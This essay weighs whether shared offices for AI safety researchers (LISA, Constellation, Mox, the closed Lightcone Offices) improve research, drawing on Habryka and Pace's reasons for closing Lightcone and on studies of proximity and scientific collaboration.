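This is weak evidence against the centres. LISA had barely opened, if it had opened at all, and the survey was about how people had come to their careers, whereas a centre mainly serves people who have already chosen theirs. But it doesn't support the fourth premise either, because nobody asked the respondents whether they worked better around other people.

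The career stories Asya collected show more clearly how meeting people can matter. Max went to the San Francisco Bay Area expecting to stay for three days. At a retreat he met someone who offered him a teaching assistant job on a machine-learning course, so he stayed for six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood Research. Gabe met the people around Constellation through a different course and then also applied to Redwood. In both stories, being there in person led to an opportunity, but neither shows whether a researcher who already has a grant and a question will answer it better in an office.

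MATS's interviews with employers offer some indirect support for the centres. Employers needed to observe candidates for a long time, which suggests that trained people often can't work well by themselves. But the employers were worried about people who perform well only under close supervision, and a shared office provides company rather than close supervision. Company can stop someone from drifting for three weeks or repeating an experiment that a colleague knows has failed. It is less likely to teach what MATS calls research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance.

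A desk also does little to help researchers through gaps between grants. Fox and colleagues hoped to offer "financial stability", but a resident whose grant ends in June still has no income in July, however low the desk fee. One reader of Asya's essay suggested a more direct remedy for people who leave secure jobs to build up the field. A funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the attempt failed and they couldn't find another decent job. A similar guarantee for researchers might give them more peace of mind than another year of free lunches.

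Even so, most people probably do better with some colleagues than with none, and research on proximity, discussed below, also supports this. The size of the benefit is much less certain. A centre with more good applicants than desks could learn a lot about it by tracking the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected, provided that both groups had grants. This would at least compare people with similar records.

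### Would other institutions make the centres redundant?

LISA opened in the year the British government began building what became the AI Safety Institute. Fox and colleagues anticipated the objection that the Institute and other new initiatives would make LISA redundant. They replied that the Institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. LISA also housed Apollo, one of the Institute's partners, so LISA and the Institute could help each other. Fox and colleagues also thought that more safety institutes were good for the field and that individuals benefited from having a choice.

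The first part of the reply is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Apollo's main business was also testing models. The better point is that a government institute hires people to do the government's work, so it can employ 200 researchers and still have no place for someone whose agenda it doesn't share. The appeal to choice is weaker, because a researcher may like having five options even if a donor has no good reason to pay for the fifth.

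Fox and colleagues also considered whether the best researchers would all find jobs in industry anyway. This matters if a small number of people produce most of the valuable work, because a centre might then be housing those who contribute least. They welcomed such moves, but also answered that industry didn't support many of the agendas they hoped to keep alive. That answer works only if some very good researchers turn down industry to pursue a neglected agenda.

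New non-profits are a more serious challenge in 2026 than they were when LISA opened. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* asks founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which is close to LISA's complaint about neglected agendas. A founder who wins $20 million can rent an office and hire an operations manager. For example, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the Bay Area by January 2027. They will have an employer and colleagues from their first day.

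Administration doesn't require a shared building either. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, manages research expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. A team could get such help and work anywhere, so the main thing that only a shared place can supply is the company of other researchers.

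New organisations can still be good tenants. A founder with $2 million and two colleagues has little use for a ten-year lease, and would probably rather spend the first year on research than on setting up an office. So the new money may well increase demand for desks among small teams, even as it gives capable individuals more chances of a salaried job. The strongest remaining claim to a subsidised desk would belong to people whose agenda no institute has adopted and whose record is too short to win a founder's grant, but they are also the hardest to admit under LISA's rules.

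## The case against, and the closing of the Lightcone Offices

A shared-office centre could do harm even if all five premises of the case for such centres are true, because the case also assumes that the world is better off when the AI safety community gets more done. In January 2023 the people who ran the Lightcone Offices said they were no longer sure of this and announced that they would close the offices, which many people were still using.

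Lightcone Infrastructure started the offices in August 2021 in a WeWork, a commercial coworking building. It wanted to find out quickly whether anyone would use such a place, and had it running within three weeks. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reports that about 500 to 600 people used the offices, counting guests and people who came to parties. Roughly 100 or more had something close to permanent access. FAR AI, AI Impacts (which studies how AI might develop) and a start-up called Encultured had their main offices there. MATS participants came for two and a half months at a time.

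Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, and Ben Pace was on the small team that managed the offices with him. On 26 January, Pace told users on the office's internal chat that the offices would close on 24 March. Lightcone had planned to move everyone to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel it was renovating, but Habryka wanted a clean break so that the team could rethink its relationship with effective altruism and the communities around it. Pace had checked with users that eight weeks' notice would give organisations time to make new plans and wouldn't disrupt any MATS mentorships. The offices cost about $110,000 a month, excluding staff time, but neither man gave the expense as his main reason for closing them.

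Habryka's main reason for closing the offices was that he had come to doubt the community they served. Pace shared many of these doubts and also thought an office was an awkward way to help anyone.

### The office as an amplifier

An office helps the people in it do more of whatever they were going to do, and it draws newcomers to them. The operator has little say in how they use that help, so an office does good only if the community it strengthens does good. Habryka had assumed for years that this community did. He thought that effective altruists, LessWrong's readers and researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and that removing obstacles for them was among the most valuable things anyone could do.

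By January 2023 he had lost much of that trust. He thought building things for this community was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify spending Lightcone's money and energy on growing it more or less indiscriminately.

The argument comes down to a multiplication:

*value of an office = extra work it makes possible × value of each unit of that work*

Suppose an office has 100 residents, who get 5 per cent more done than they would elsewhere if it is badly run and 20 per cent more if it is well run. Even the badly run office adds five person-years of work each year.

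| | Each extra person-year does 1 unit of good | Each extra person-year does 1 unit of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Badly run office (5 extra person-years) | +5 | −5 |
| Well-run office (20 extra person-years) | +20 | −20 |

In the cases in the right-hand column, good food and lively lunches make matters worse because they help people get more done, so a cold office with no phone booths would do less harm.

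This matters even if harm is the less likely outcome. Suppose each extra person-year has a 60 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 2 units of harm. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. On average, the well-run office then does 4 units of net harm a year and the badly run one only 1. With these stakes, a donor would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the community did good before funding any office. Habryka gave no numbers like these, but with such numbers someone could respect most of the residents, as he said he did, and still want to close the building.

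### Why he stopped trusting the community

FTX, a crypto exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka thought the scale of FTX was unusual, but he saw the same laxness about honesty in much of the community, and the same readiness to pursue aggressive plans because the ends seemed good.

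He was also worried about AI companies. He believed that people and ideas from these communities had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they had probably brought powerful AI closer. He suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so drawn a great deal of investment into the industry. He said that Anthropic's plan seemed to depend on trusting its leaders, and that he could barely distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Still, he was quite uncertain about this. A reader asked how much the community had sped AI up, and the reply gave perhaps a 3 per cent chance that it was by more than a decade.

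This history doesn't show what effect the offices had. All three companies existed before August 2021, so the offices can't have helped to found them. The multiplication also depends on the extra work that an office causes, which may be much better or worse than the community's past record. Someone who finished an interpretability paper at a Lightcone desk, for example, didn't thereby help to start another AI company. Habryka's case also depends on the claim that people and resources given to this community tend to end up in the wrong places. That is plausible, and the later movement of centre residents into AI companies gives it some support, but he gave no example of the offices causing harm in this way. He did worry that they had entrenched a status hierarchy, partly by excluding people who were slightly awkward.

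Readers also disputed Habryka's picture of the field. He thought that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make alignment look respectable, rather than to solve it. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one reader put that fraction at 10 to 20 per cent. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that some of his team's work, and especially his own, was meant to persuade colleagues that the problem was real, but he defended this as worth doing and listed much other work aimed at solutions. A third reader had cut their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80 per cent to between 1 and 10 per cent, and concluded that Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they realised. Whether someone thought the offices had done good could therefore depend on their views about AI, even if they agreed with others about what had happened there.

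Habryka also doubted his own motives. In October 2022, a few weeks before FTX fell, he wrote a long list of reasons for gloom. Towards the end, he suspected that some of his gloom came from feeling alienated as his surroundings became more professional, and he noted that people who feel this way often invent elaborate justifications for preferring the old days. He wrote the list before the FTX scandal, so he wasn't simply reacting to it, but this also means that much of his case came from a general impression of the community, which is hard for others to check.

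### Leave, or try to improve it?

In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad* (2023), a published conversation with Habryka, kave pointed out that believing a community does harm on balance could be a reason to stay and fix things rather than to stop working in it. A community consists of what its members do, so Habryka could change its character by building something good inside it.

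Habryka replied that to keep his place in the community he had to keep giving it resources. He expected to have a large effect on its strength but wasn't sure he would have much on its direction. He compared his position to working for a company whose chief executive is easily manipulated, where doing your job well gives you no control over the result.

kave also denied that Lightcone was empowering people indiscriminately. Habryka wrote influential comments on LessWrong, moderated it, recruited writers and could decide which posts to promote. This is a better defence of running a forum than of running an office. A moderator can promote one essay and remove another by the same person, while the operator of an office mostly has to choose between admitting someone and keeping them out. If Habryka was right that he could add strength but not judgement, this was probably truer of the offices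 than of anything else Lightcone ran.

It is also unclear how much the closure weakened the community. One reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* believed that the organisations using the offices had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funding that supported Lightcone. FAR AI, one of the three main tenants, opened FAR.Labs that same month. If donors paid for a replacement, the closure took little away from the community, whether the community was doing good or harm. It did free Lightcone's staff for other work and let Habryka stop building something he no longer believed in.

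### Pace's practical objections

Pace's other objections would apply even to an office full of people doing excellent work. He had hoped to improve the culture, for instance by raising the standard of argument or helping people start more projects, but running an office gave him little room to experiment. Once he had promised people desks, the natural thing was to provide them and stay out of the way. After a bad workshop, an organiser can run a different one the next month, but changing an office every month would annoy people who have arranged their working lives around it.

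He also thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week in the building, and ideally about half, to see how the place was working, what was bothering people and how the culture was changing. The team was busy with the Rose Garden Inn as well, so it had to split its time between the two sites. Surveys and keycard records would not have told staff much about whether people were still willing to criticise one another's ideas.

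Pace's third complaint was that MATS participants got two and a half months in the offices before the Lightcone team knew much about them. He would have preferred to meet people at a workshop of about four days, think through some problems with them, and then put much more effort into a few of them. Instead, Lightcone spent nearly as much on people it would never have picked as on those it most wanted to help.

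He was also disappointed that, as he saw it, few residents invested in each other's growth and few new collaborations formed. The exceptions he named included a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values. He wasn't sure why there weren't more collaborations, though he noted that an office is only part of people's lives.

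Pace wrote this quickly, and some of it describes his hopes more than a failure. He took songs and in-jokes as a sign that people were putting their hearts into a place, but a researcher who wanted a quiet desk and two useful conversations a week may have been satisfied with an office that never developed them.

### What the users told him

Before the announcement, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 individuals, for about 45 minutes on average. He asked how the closure would affect them and how Lightcone could make it easier. They told him about several good effects of the offices that he hadn't known of, and he came away more hopeful about building something similar in future. He didn't say what the effects were, and people about to lose an office have a reason to speak well of it. Still, the interviews suggest that he didn't know all the offices' benefits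 even after managing them for a year and a half.

These interviews count against Pace's practical objections much more than against Habryka's argument. If the offices helped people more than Pace had thought, that makes them better only if the community was doing good, and worse otherwise. The same applies to the MATS participant's report of learning more than three times as fast among other alignment researchers. Habryka could be right however much users praise an office, so its defenders have to argue about what those users go on to do.

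### Could Lightcone have chosen better people?

Several readers of the announcement wondered why Lightcone didn't just select more carefully and keep out any effective altruists with bad judgement or bad ethics. This would change the second number in the multiplication, and a small improvement might be enough. For example, if 90 residents each do 1 unit of good and ten each do 10 units of harm, the total is −10. Keeping out two of those ten would raise it to +10.

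Pace replied in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the offices were meant to serve the whole effective altruism community, and that Lightcone alone didn't get to decide who belonged to it. He had often welcomed people whose work didn't excite him, such as the first effective altruist from a particular country, because he thought the community would benefit from better connections. This explains why Lightcone admitted the people it did, but it doesn't show that a different office would have failed. Lightcone could have kept the building and stopped trying to serve a whole community, and Pace wanted to be much stricter about who could join whatever he built next.

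Recognising the right people is harder. One of Pace's interviewees often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or was working out how to win rewards, because both kinds asked much the same questions. People who do serious damage may also have excellent reputations beforehand, as Bankman-Fried did. Users disagreed about what to select for. One who had worked in the offices almost from the start advised choosing people who wanted to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over people who wanted to reduce the risk from AI. Another strongly disagreed, because this would commit an office to one way of doing the research.

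Lightcone has since become more confident that it can tell early whether someone fits. *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out* (2025), an internal memo edited for publication, draws on its experience with both the offices and LessWrong. It advises finding out quickly whether someone fits and, if they don't, asking them to leave before they have built their life around the place. In the comments, the memo's author said that a bad fit was usually quite obvious. A sceptical reader guessed that, once moderators had removed obviously poor contributions, the odds were at least 20 to 1 that any remaining newcomer was a good fit, and that some of the community's worst enemies would have passed such a test.

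With odds like these, even fairly accurate screening rejects many suitable people. In a pool of 210 applicants, for example, 200 might be good residents and ten might not. A process that catches eight of the ten, but wrongly rejects one in ten of the rest, turns away 28 people, 20 of whom would have been fine. That could be worthwhile if the eight would have done great damage, but not if they would only have been boring to share an office with.

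### Lighthaven

Lightcone Infrastructure turned the inn into Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings that it rents out for conferences, retreats and longer programmes. This is close to what Pace said he wanted when the offices closed, which was a sort of continuous festival of events for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent alignment researchers. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the campus ran more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees.

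A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked how Lightcone could treat Lighthaven as a priority in early 2025 when it had said two years earlier that the offices might be harmful. Habryka replied that Lighthaven had only about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. He felt good about supporting all of them, but would have felt conflicted at best about supporting everyone who had used the offices in the same way. Lighthaven also charges for most things and holds large events with people from neighbouring communities, which he thought made it less insular. Pace added that the team had never concluded that in-person meeting places were unimportant.

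The new arrangement deals well with Pace's complaints. Because events end, the staff can change how they run the next one, and they can get to know someone over a weekend before offering anything longer. If a visitor turns out to be a fraud, Lightcone will have supported him for three days, whereas it could have supported an early resident of the offices for a year and a half.

Running conferences instead of offices deals less completely with Habryka's argument against strengthening the community, because a conference can recruit people, raise reputations and attract donors at least as well as a shared office can. When Lightcone raised money in 2024, it described itself in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* as the primary infrastructure provider for the rationality and AI safety communities, so it was still strengthening much the same people. Habryka had become choosier about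 who received long-term support, and he was evidently more confident that the rest of the work did good. He might well be right, but an outsider who accepted his argument in 2023 would need a fuller explanation of why the community had become safer to strengthen.

### What carries over to other centres

The multiplication applies to any centre, because every centre exists to make its users more effective. Habryka's pessimism about the second number applies less readily, and a centre elsewhere with other tenants needs its own assessment. He was judging a particular group of people in Berkeley around 2022, most of them connected with effective altruism, when FTX had just failed and some of them had helped to start companies that he feared.

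Constellation has the most direct connection with those companies, since its staff support fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI. This support is one of the best things Constellation does if safety researchers make the companies safer. But if they mainly lend the companies respectability, it does harm, and more harm the better Constellation does it. The same question applies to LISA, though less strongly, because it has counted jobs in industry among its successes. Mox's overall effect is harder to assess because it supports such different kinds of project, from animal welfare to robots.

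Pace's objection that offices are hard to change applies to any centre that promises people long-term desks. LISA managed to simplify its memberships between its opening and late 2025, but this made each individual's place less secure. The need to be present, which Pace also raised, is mostly a problem for operators with more than one site. FAR.AI's staff share FAR.Labs with the tenants, so they should notice fairly soon if something goes wrong. Constellation's visiting fellowships are a workable remedy for the problem of supporting people before knowing them, since they give both sides a few months to find out whether a longer stay makes sense.

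Nobody seems to have published a comparably detailed case against Constellation, LISA or Mox in 2025 or 2026. This is only slight evidence that they have avoided Lightcone's problems, because the people who know a centre best usually want to keep working there or be invited back, and its operators need to renew their grants. Habryka and Pace could be unusually frank because they had already decided to close the Lightcone Offices. The other centres could at least conduct interviews like Pace's, preferably early enough to act on the answers.

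## Does working side by side improve research?

The case for shared-office centres depends on residents getting something from their neighbours that they couldn't get by working alone with an internet connection. Suppose a researcher who studies deception in AI models takes a desk at a centre. She might meet someone there and write a paper with him. She might ask the person at the next desk why her training run keeps crashing, and save two days. She might learn at lunch which software is worth using and which published results nobody has managed to reproduce, things people seldom write down. Or she might work harder because everyone around her is working.

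| How proximity might help | What evidence it would leave | What would happen if she moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a collaborator | Joint papers or grant applications by people who hadn't worked together before | The collaboration could continue at a distance |
| Quick help with a problem | Little in public; perhaps a line of thanks, or shorter delays in a work diary | The help would mostly stop |
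| Unwritten know-how | People taking up tools, methods and reading that their neighbours already used | She would keep what she had learned but learn less from then on |
| Motivation | More hours worked and more drafts finished, whatever the neighbours study | The effect would probably fade |

Collaboration is much easier to study than quick help or motivation, because published papers show who works with whom. The other two leave almost no public record, though they may be what many residents value most. If motivation accounted for most of the benefit, an ordinary coworking office shared with people from other fields would do nearly as well, and the centres would not need to select residents by field.

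### Neighbours who choose each other

Thomas Allen's 1977 book *Managing the Flow of Technology* is about how technical information spreads inside research and development organisations. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) cites it as early support for the view that ideas spread mainly between people who are physically close. The paper also cites a 1950 study by Leon Festinger and colleagues of a housing community where distances of 22 to 88 feet (about 7 to 27 metres) seemed to be a major influence on whether people became friends.

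Most evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because people choose their neighbours. Two interpretability researchers who have already planned a paper may ask for adjoining desks. A survey of the office a year later would show that neighbours write more papers together, even if the desks had made no difference.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) shows how misleading such a survey could be. On the Jussieu science campus in Paris, two laboratories in the same building were at one time 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as two in different buildings. The campus then had to move its laboratories for reasons unrelated to their research. During the moves, laboratories that shared a building were only 14 per cent more likely to collaborate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

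Random seating avoids this problem. Old friends and strangers are then equally likely to become neighbours, so a later difference between near and distant pairs must come from the distance or from luck. With enough pairs, luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Few employers assign seats at random, but an accident sometimes produces a seating arrangement that works almost as well for this comparison.

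### The asbestos moves at Jussieu

After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate agency spent 17 years from 1997 removing it from the Jussieu campus, section by section. Laboratories often had to leave at short notice, with little say over where they went. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs.

Catalini measured the change in each pair of laboratories' chance of collaborating after a move, then subtracted the change over the same years among pairs the move hadn't affected. Economists call this difference-in-differences. For example, if a pair's yearly chance of collaborating rises from 1 to 3 per cent after a move, while the chance for other pairs rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the estimated effect of the move is 1.5 percentage points. Permanent reasons for two laboratories to work together, such as a shared subject, don't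 affect the estimate because they applied both before and after the move.

The method would still fail if laboratories had used their influence to move next to partners they had recently found. In that case, collaboration should have started rising before the moves, but it didn't.

After moving into the same building, a pair of researchers was 3.5 times as likely to write a paper together in a given year. Collaboration was rare to begin with, at about 0.4 per cent of all pairs in a typical year, so the increase was about 1.5 percentage points. Across all 383 new pairs of neighbours, that would be five or six extra collaborating pairs a year.

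The increase also took two years or more to appear. AI safety projects are often quicker than laboratory science, so the delay at a centre might be shorter, but someone who stays for three months probably shouldn't count on finding a new co-author through chance meetings. Likewise, a centre that has produced few new partnerships after a year could still be working as well as Jussieu did.

Separation had no clear effect on collaboration overall, which suggests that proximity mainly helped scientists find each other, and that they could then keep working together from different buildings. Clancy, who reviewed this and other research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly concluded that proximity matters for starting relationships but much less for keeping them productive. If this is right, a centre might get most of the benefit from a well-planned visit of a few months, followed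 by video calls.

The gains from sharing a building were also clearest among laboratories that had used different keywords and cited different literature. Laboratories with similar interests presumably already knew of each other from journals and conferences. Two interpretability researchers who read the same forum every day may likewise gain little from an introduction, though they could still help each other in other ways.

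Catalini also found some evidence that know-how passes between neighbouring laboratories. Laboratories that became neighbours began to cite more of the same work, even in papers they wrote separately, while those that moved apart grew less alike.

When neighbouring laboratories collaborated, their papers were 1.36 times as likely to reach the top quarter for citations, but probably also more likely to land in the bottom quarter. Catalini argues that easy meetings help people put more effort into a good idea but also make a mediocre idea seem worth finishing. A centre might therefore produce more papers at both extremes of quality.

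During the moves, laboratories collaborated more with others in their building, but their collaboration with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more. The share of international partners on their papers also fell slightly. A resident who starts a project with the person at the next desk may have given up one with someone elsewhere, and the centre wouldn't know about the project that was dropped.

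### Ninety minutes with strangers

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered researchers up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues turned the application process into an experiment, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events, and 402 people came.

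Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 402 researchers to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. Each person had a poster that described a medical problem, why it mattered and what they needed to solve it. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other. The main advantage of sharing a room was therefore having met.

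Two people who had shared a room had a 0.28 per cent chance of applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent for two people who had been in different rooms. This 75 per cent increase was only borderline statistically significant. Twelve rooms of about 33 people contain roughly 6,500 pairs, so the increase amounts to about eight extra pairs of applicants.

Eight pairs is still a good result for one evening, if they added to the total number of collaborations. World Bank's *Co-authorship has become increasingly common in economics*, a blog post on the experiment, cautioned that measuring the effect of pairings raises issues that the paper didn't fully deal with. Substitution could be one of them. Each faculty member could lead only one grant application, so a researcher who teamed up with someone from the room might otherwise have chosen a partner from outside it. The experiment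 is good evidence that meeting people changes who works with whom, but much weaker evidence that it leads to more research.

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, used electronic badge records of who interacted with whom at the events and followed the participants' publications for six years. Among pairs with some common interests, those who interacted went on to write 1.2 more papers together than comparable pairs who didn't. But among people in the same medical field, those who interacted wrote about one fewer paper together and cited each other less. Lane and colleagues suggest that people in the same field may see each other as competitors.

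This is odd, because Boudreau and colleagues had found the strongest effect on grant applications among people in the same clinical area. Perhaps specialists find it easy to start a project together but harder to continue once they want credit for similar discoveries. The numbers are also surprisingly large given that fewer than three pairs in a thousand applied for a grant together, so the direction of the results is probably more reliable than their size. Still, the best neighbour for a researcher may not be someone working on the same thing.

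### Twenty metres

Roche and colleagues studied one of the largest technology coworking spaces in the United States, a building much more like Mox or Constellation. It had 207 rooms on five floors, and 251 start-ups worked there between August 2014 and January 2017. When a room became free, the managers offered it to a start-up on the waiting list, giving priority to technology companies and local ones.

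An earlier version of the paper, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, called this assignment random. The later version calls it "exogenous", which means that something other than the start-ups' own preferences decided it. This is more accurate, since a waiting list doesn't assign places at random. But Roche and colleagues found that neighbouring start-ups were no more alike than distant ones, for instance in industry or type of customer.

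To trace know-how, they looked at the software behind each company's website, such as tools for tracking errors or visitors. A database recorded the week each company adopted a new tool, so they could see whether another start-up on the same floor had already been using it. They had 10,840 pairs to compare.

A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from a company within 20 metres' walk. Beyond that distance, a company on the same floor had no more influence than one on another floor. A kitchen or other common area on the path between the two companies' rooms extended the range to about 30 metres.

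Neighbours mattered most when a company had many tools to choose from or needed a type of tool it had never used. When there were only a few options, distance made no difference. This pattern suggests that neighbours were giving advice, which people need most when a choice is confusing.

The building also held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people, and staff recorded the order in which they arrived. Near neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches and to arrive within five places of each other in the queue. Start-ups that socialised tended to adopt more of each other's tools, especially if they were otherwise dissimilar. Those that attended lunches and had a moderate mixture of neighbours were the most likely to raise money. But start-ups chose whether to go to lunch, and confident founders may be good at both making friends and raising money, so this last result is weaker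 evidence of cause and effect than the results on distance.

If researchers are like these start-ups, a centre's size is a poor guide to how much its residents gain. An office of sixty people has 1,770 possible pairs, but many of them may sit too far apart to affect each other. In a four-floor centre such as Constellation or Mox, moving the coffee machine might help residents more than filling another floor.

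But adopting a web tool is very different from having a good research idea, and Roche and colleagues didn't show that the adopted tools were better. Their data also predate AI models that could competently debug code or recommend software. A researcher in 2026 can ask a model many small technical questions before asking a neighbour, so this kind of help from neighbours is probably worth less than it was, though they are still useful for telling her when she has chosen the wrong problem.

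### Do distant teams do worse?

Many residents of a centre write papers with people who live elsewhere, so it matters whether teams need to be in the same place. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) used 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications to compare teams within one city with teams spread across several. They measured whether a paper was disruptive, meaning that later authors tended to cite it without also citing the older work it built on.

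Among teams in one city, 28 per cent of papers were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent among teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. But these teams differed in many other ways. After Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors, the figures were 20.4 and 19.5 per cent, so most of the gap disappeared. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average, so judging papers by citations would make distance look beneficial.

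Lin and colleagues found a larger difference in what team members did, using statements of who contributed what to 89,575 papers in leading journals. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, their chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63 to 51 per cent, while their chance of performing experiments hardly changed.

The difference was greatest for junior people. In local teams, two authors had about a 34 per cent chance of conceiving the research together, however unequal their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33 per cent for authors with equal citation counts and only 23 per cent for the most unequal pairs. This fits one of the main hopes behind the centres, that a newcomer who shares an office with senior researchers will get to help choose the research question. It isn't proof, because a senior scientist may seek a remote collaborator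 specifically when she needs someone to run a particular analysis.

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) reached a different conclusion about recent years. Their paper, *Disrupting Science*, compares papers that teams wrote while working in one place with those they wrote after splitting up. Splitting up made breakthroughs less likely, but a VoxEU column on the same research, also titled *Disrupting science*, reports that the effect reversed after 2010, probably because the technology for working at a distance had improved. The University of Oxford announced the findings under the headline "Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely".

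Lin and colleagues found a penalty for remote teams in every period, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it had become an advantage by the time the first of the AI safety centres opened. The studies disagree even though Carl Benedikt Frey worked on both, and the result seems to depend a good deal on the method. Lin and colleagues also counted a team as local if its members were in the same city. Two Londoners who worked from home and met once a month would qualify, so the study can't show that teams need to share an office.

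### What the centres can show

None of this research studied AI safety researchers, and the centres' own evidence is mainly what their users have said. One of LISA's testimonials is from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who mentored Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall in MATS while they used LISA as their office. The two wrote *Copy Suppression*, a paper on a mechanism inside a language model. Nanda called the paper a valuable contribution to the field and said he was glad LISA existed to host them.

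Conmy and McDougall also had Nanda as a mentor, a place in MATS and each other's help. If they had worked in a university library instead, they might have written the same paper, a worse one or none. Nanda didn't claim to know which, and it would be hard for him to find out. Joseph Miller's testimonial is a little more informative, because he described useful conversations in the office with Hoagy Cunningham about autoencoders, as well as the questions he put to Conmy. Papers don't record this kind of quick help, though Miller might have got some of it by email.

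Two other testimonials offer less evidence about research. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI was impressed by how many talented junior researchers he met during a visit of several days. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that London needed a shared space and that LISA was the only real candidate. He may well have been right, but he was arguing for the centre before it had results.

Mox published some comments from a survey of its members in August. Gavriel Kleinwaks wrote that she could walk up to anyone and have an interesting conversation, and that everyone she had met welcomed questions about their work. Venki Kumar estimated that a month at Mox offered about 0.3 times as much as the Manifest conference. Mox didn't say how many members answered the survey or how it chose the comments. People who had stopped coming were presumably less likely to reply.

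When Mox was raising money, some supporters tried to say what would have happened without it. One thought that moving into AI safety, running events and starting a fellowship would have been at least three to five times as hard. Another said he wouldn't have met several people he works with every day. These are the right comparisons, but people are bad at imagining how their lives would otherwise have gone. Someone who hadn't met her colleagues at Mox might have met others elsewhere and been just as grateful for them.

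A list of papers also doesn't show how many would have been written without the centre. Suppose a centre chooses its 40 residents for their research records, and they write 60 papers in a year. The centre added four papers if they would have written 56 at home, and 24 if they would have written 36, but the list would be the same in both cases. Comparing the residents with rejected applicants wouldn't show the centre's effect either, because a centre that selects well will have rejected people who were going to write fewer papers anyway.

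Unfavourable impressions are no easier to interpret. Ben Pace was disappointed by how few new collaborations formed in the Lightcone Offices, though in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* he made an exception for people who already had a long history together. This is roughly what one would expect from the research. The offices were open for only 19 months, and new neighbours at Jussieu took at least two years to start writing papers together. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, an early account of the Harvard experiment, also reported a larger effect on people who had already been co-authors.

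The number of extra partnerships would also have been small. An office of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs. If sharing it raised each pair's chance of working together by as much as sharing a room did at Harvard, about six extra partnerships would form. A manager could easily overlook them or be disappointed by so few.

Many alignment researchers had told Oliver Habryka that their thinking improved after they left Berkeley or distanced themselves from its community. He didn't know whether their work had improved. Their reports have the same weakness as the testimonials for the centres, since people who regretted leaving may have been less keen to tell him.

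A student effective altruism group at Yale tried more carefully to weigh an office against the alternatives. For one semester it rented a room about eight minutes' walk from the centre of campus, at around $2,500 a month. Some discussion groups carried on talking there after their sessions ended, but far fewer people used the office than its managers had hoped. The regulars became friends but didn't discuss the group's ideas very much, and some of the most committed visitors would have been committed without the office.

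The two managers of the Yale office together spent about five hours a week on it. One was fairly confident that they would have achieved more by spending the time on one-to-one conversations, and the group decided not to continue. Students who can work anywhere on campus need an office less than an independent researcher in London does, and this one was a single room in an inconvenient location. The Yale experience is useful mainly because a manager compared the office with another use of the same hours, which the larger centres rarely do in public.

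### A lottery for desks

A centre could measure its effect on individual researchers by allocating some of its desks at random. Staff would first use their normal standards to decide which applicants they would be happy to admit. If these applicants outnumbered the desks, staff would choose among them by lottery. Everyone admitted would still meet the centre's standards, and the centre would give up only its guesses about which good applicants were slightly better.

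Everyone in the lottery should already have funding for the period of the test. Otherwise, the winners might do better because having a desk helped them get a grant, rather than because they worked beside other researchers. Two people who apply as a team should count as one entry. The centre should announce in advance what it will measure. One good measure would be the quality of each person's best piece of work after two years, as judged by outside researchers who don't know who won a desk. The centre could also use short monthly surveys to track new collaborators, help received and hours worked.

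The analysis has to compare everyone who won a desk, including those who never turned up, with everyone who lost. People who abandon a desk may be those whose research is going badly, in which case leaving them out would make the centre look better than it is.

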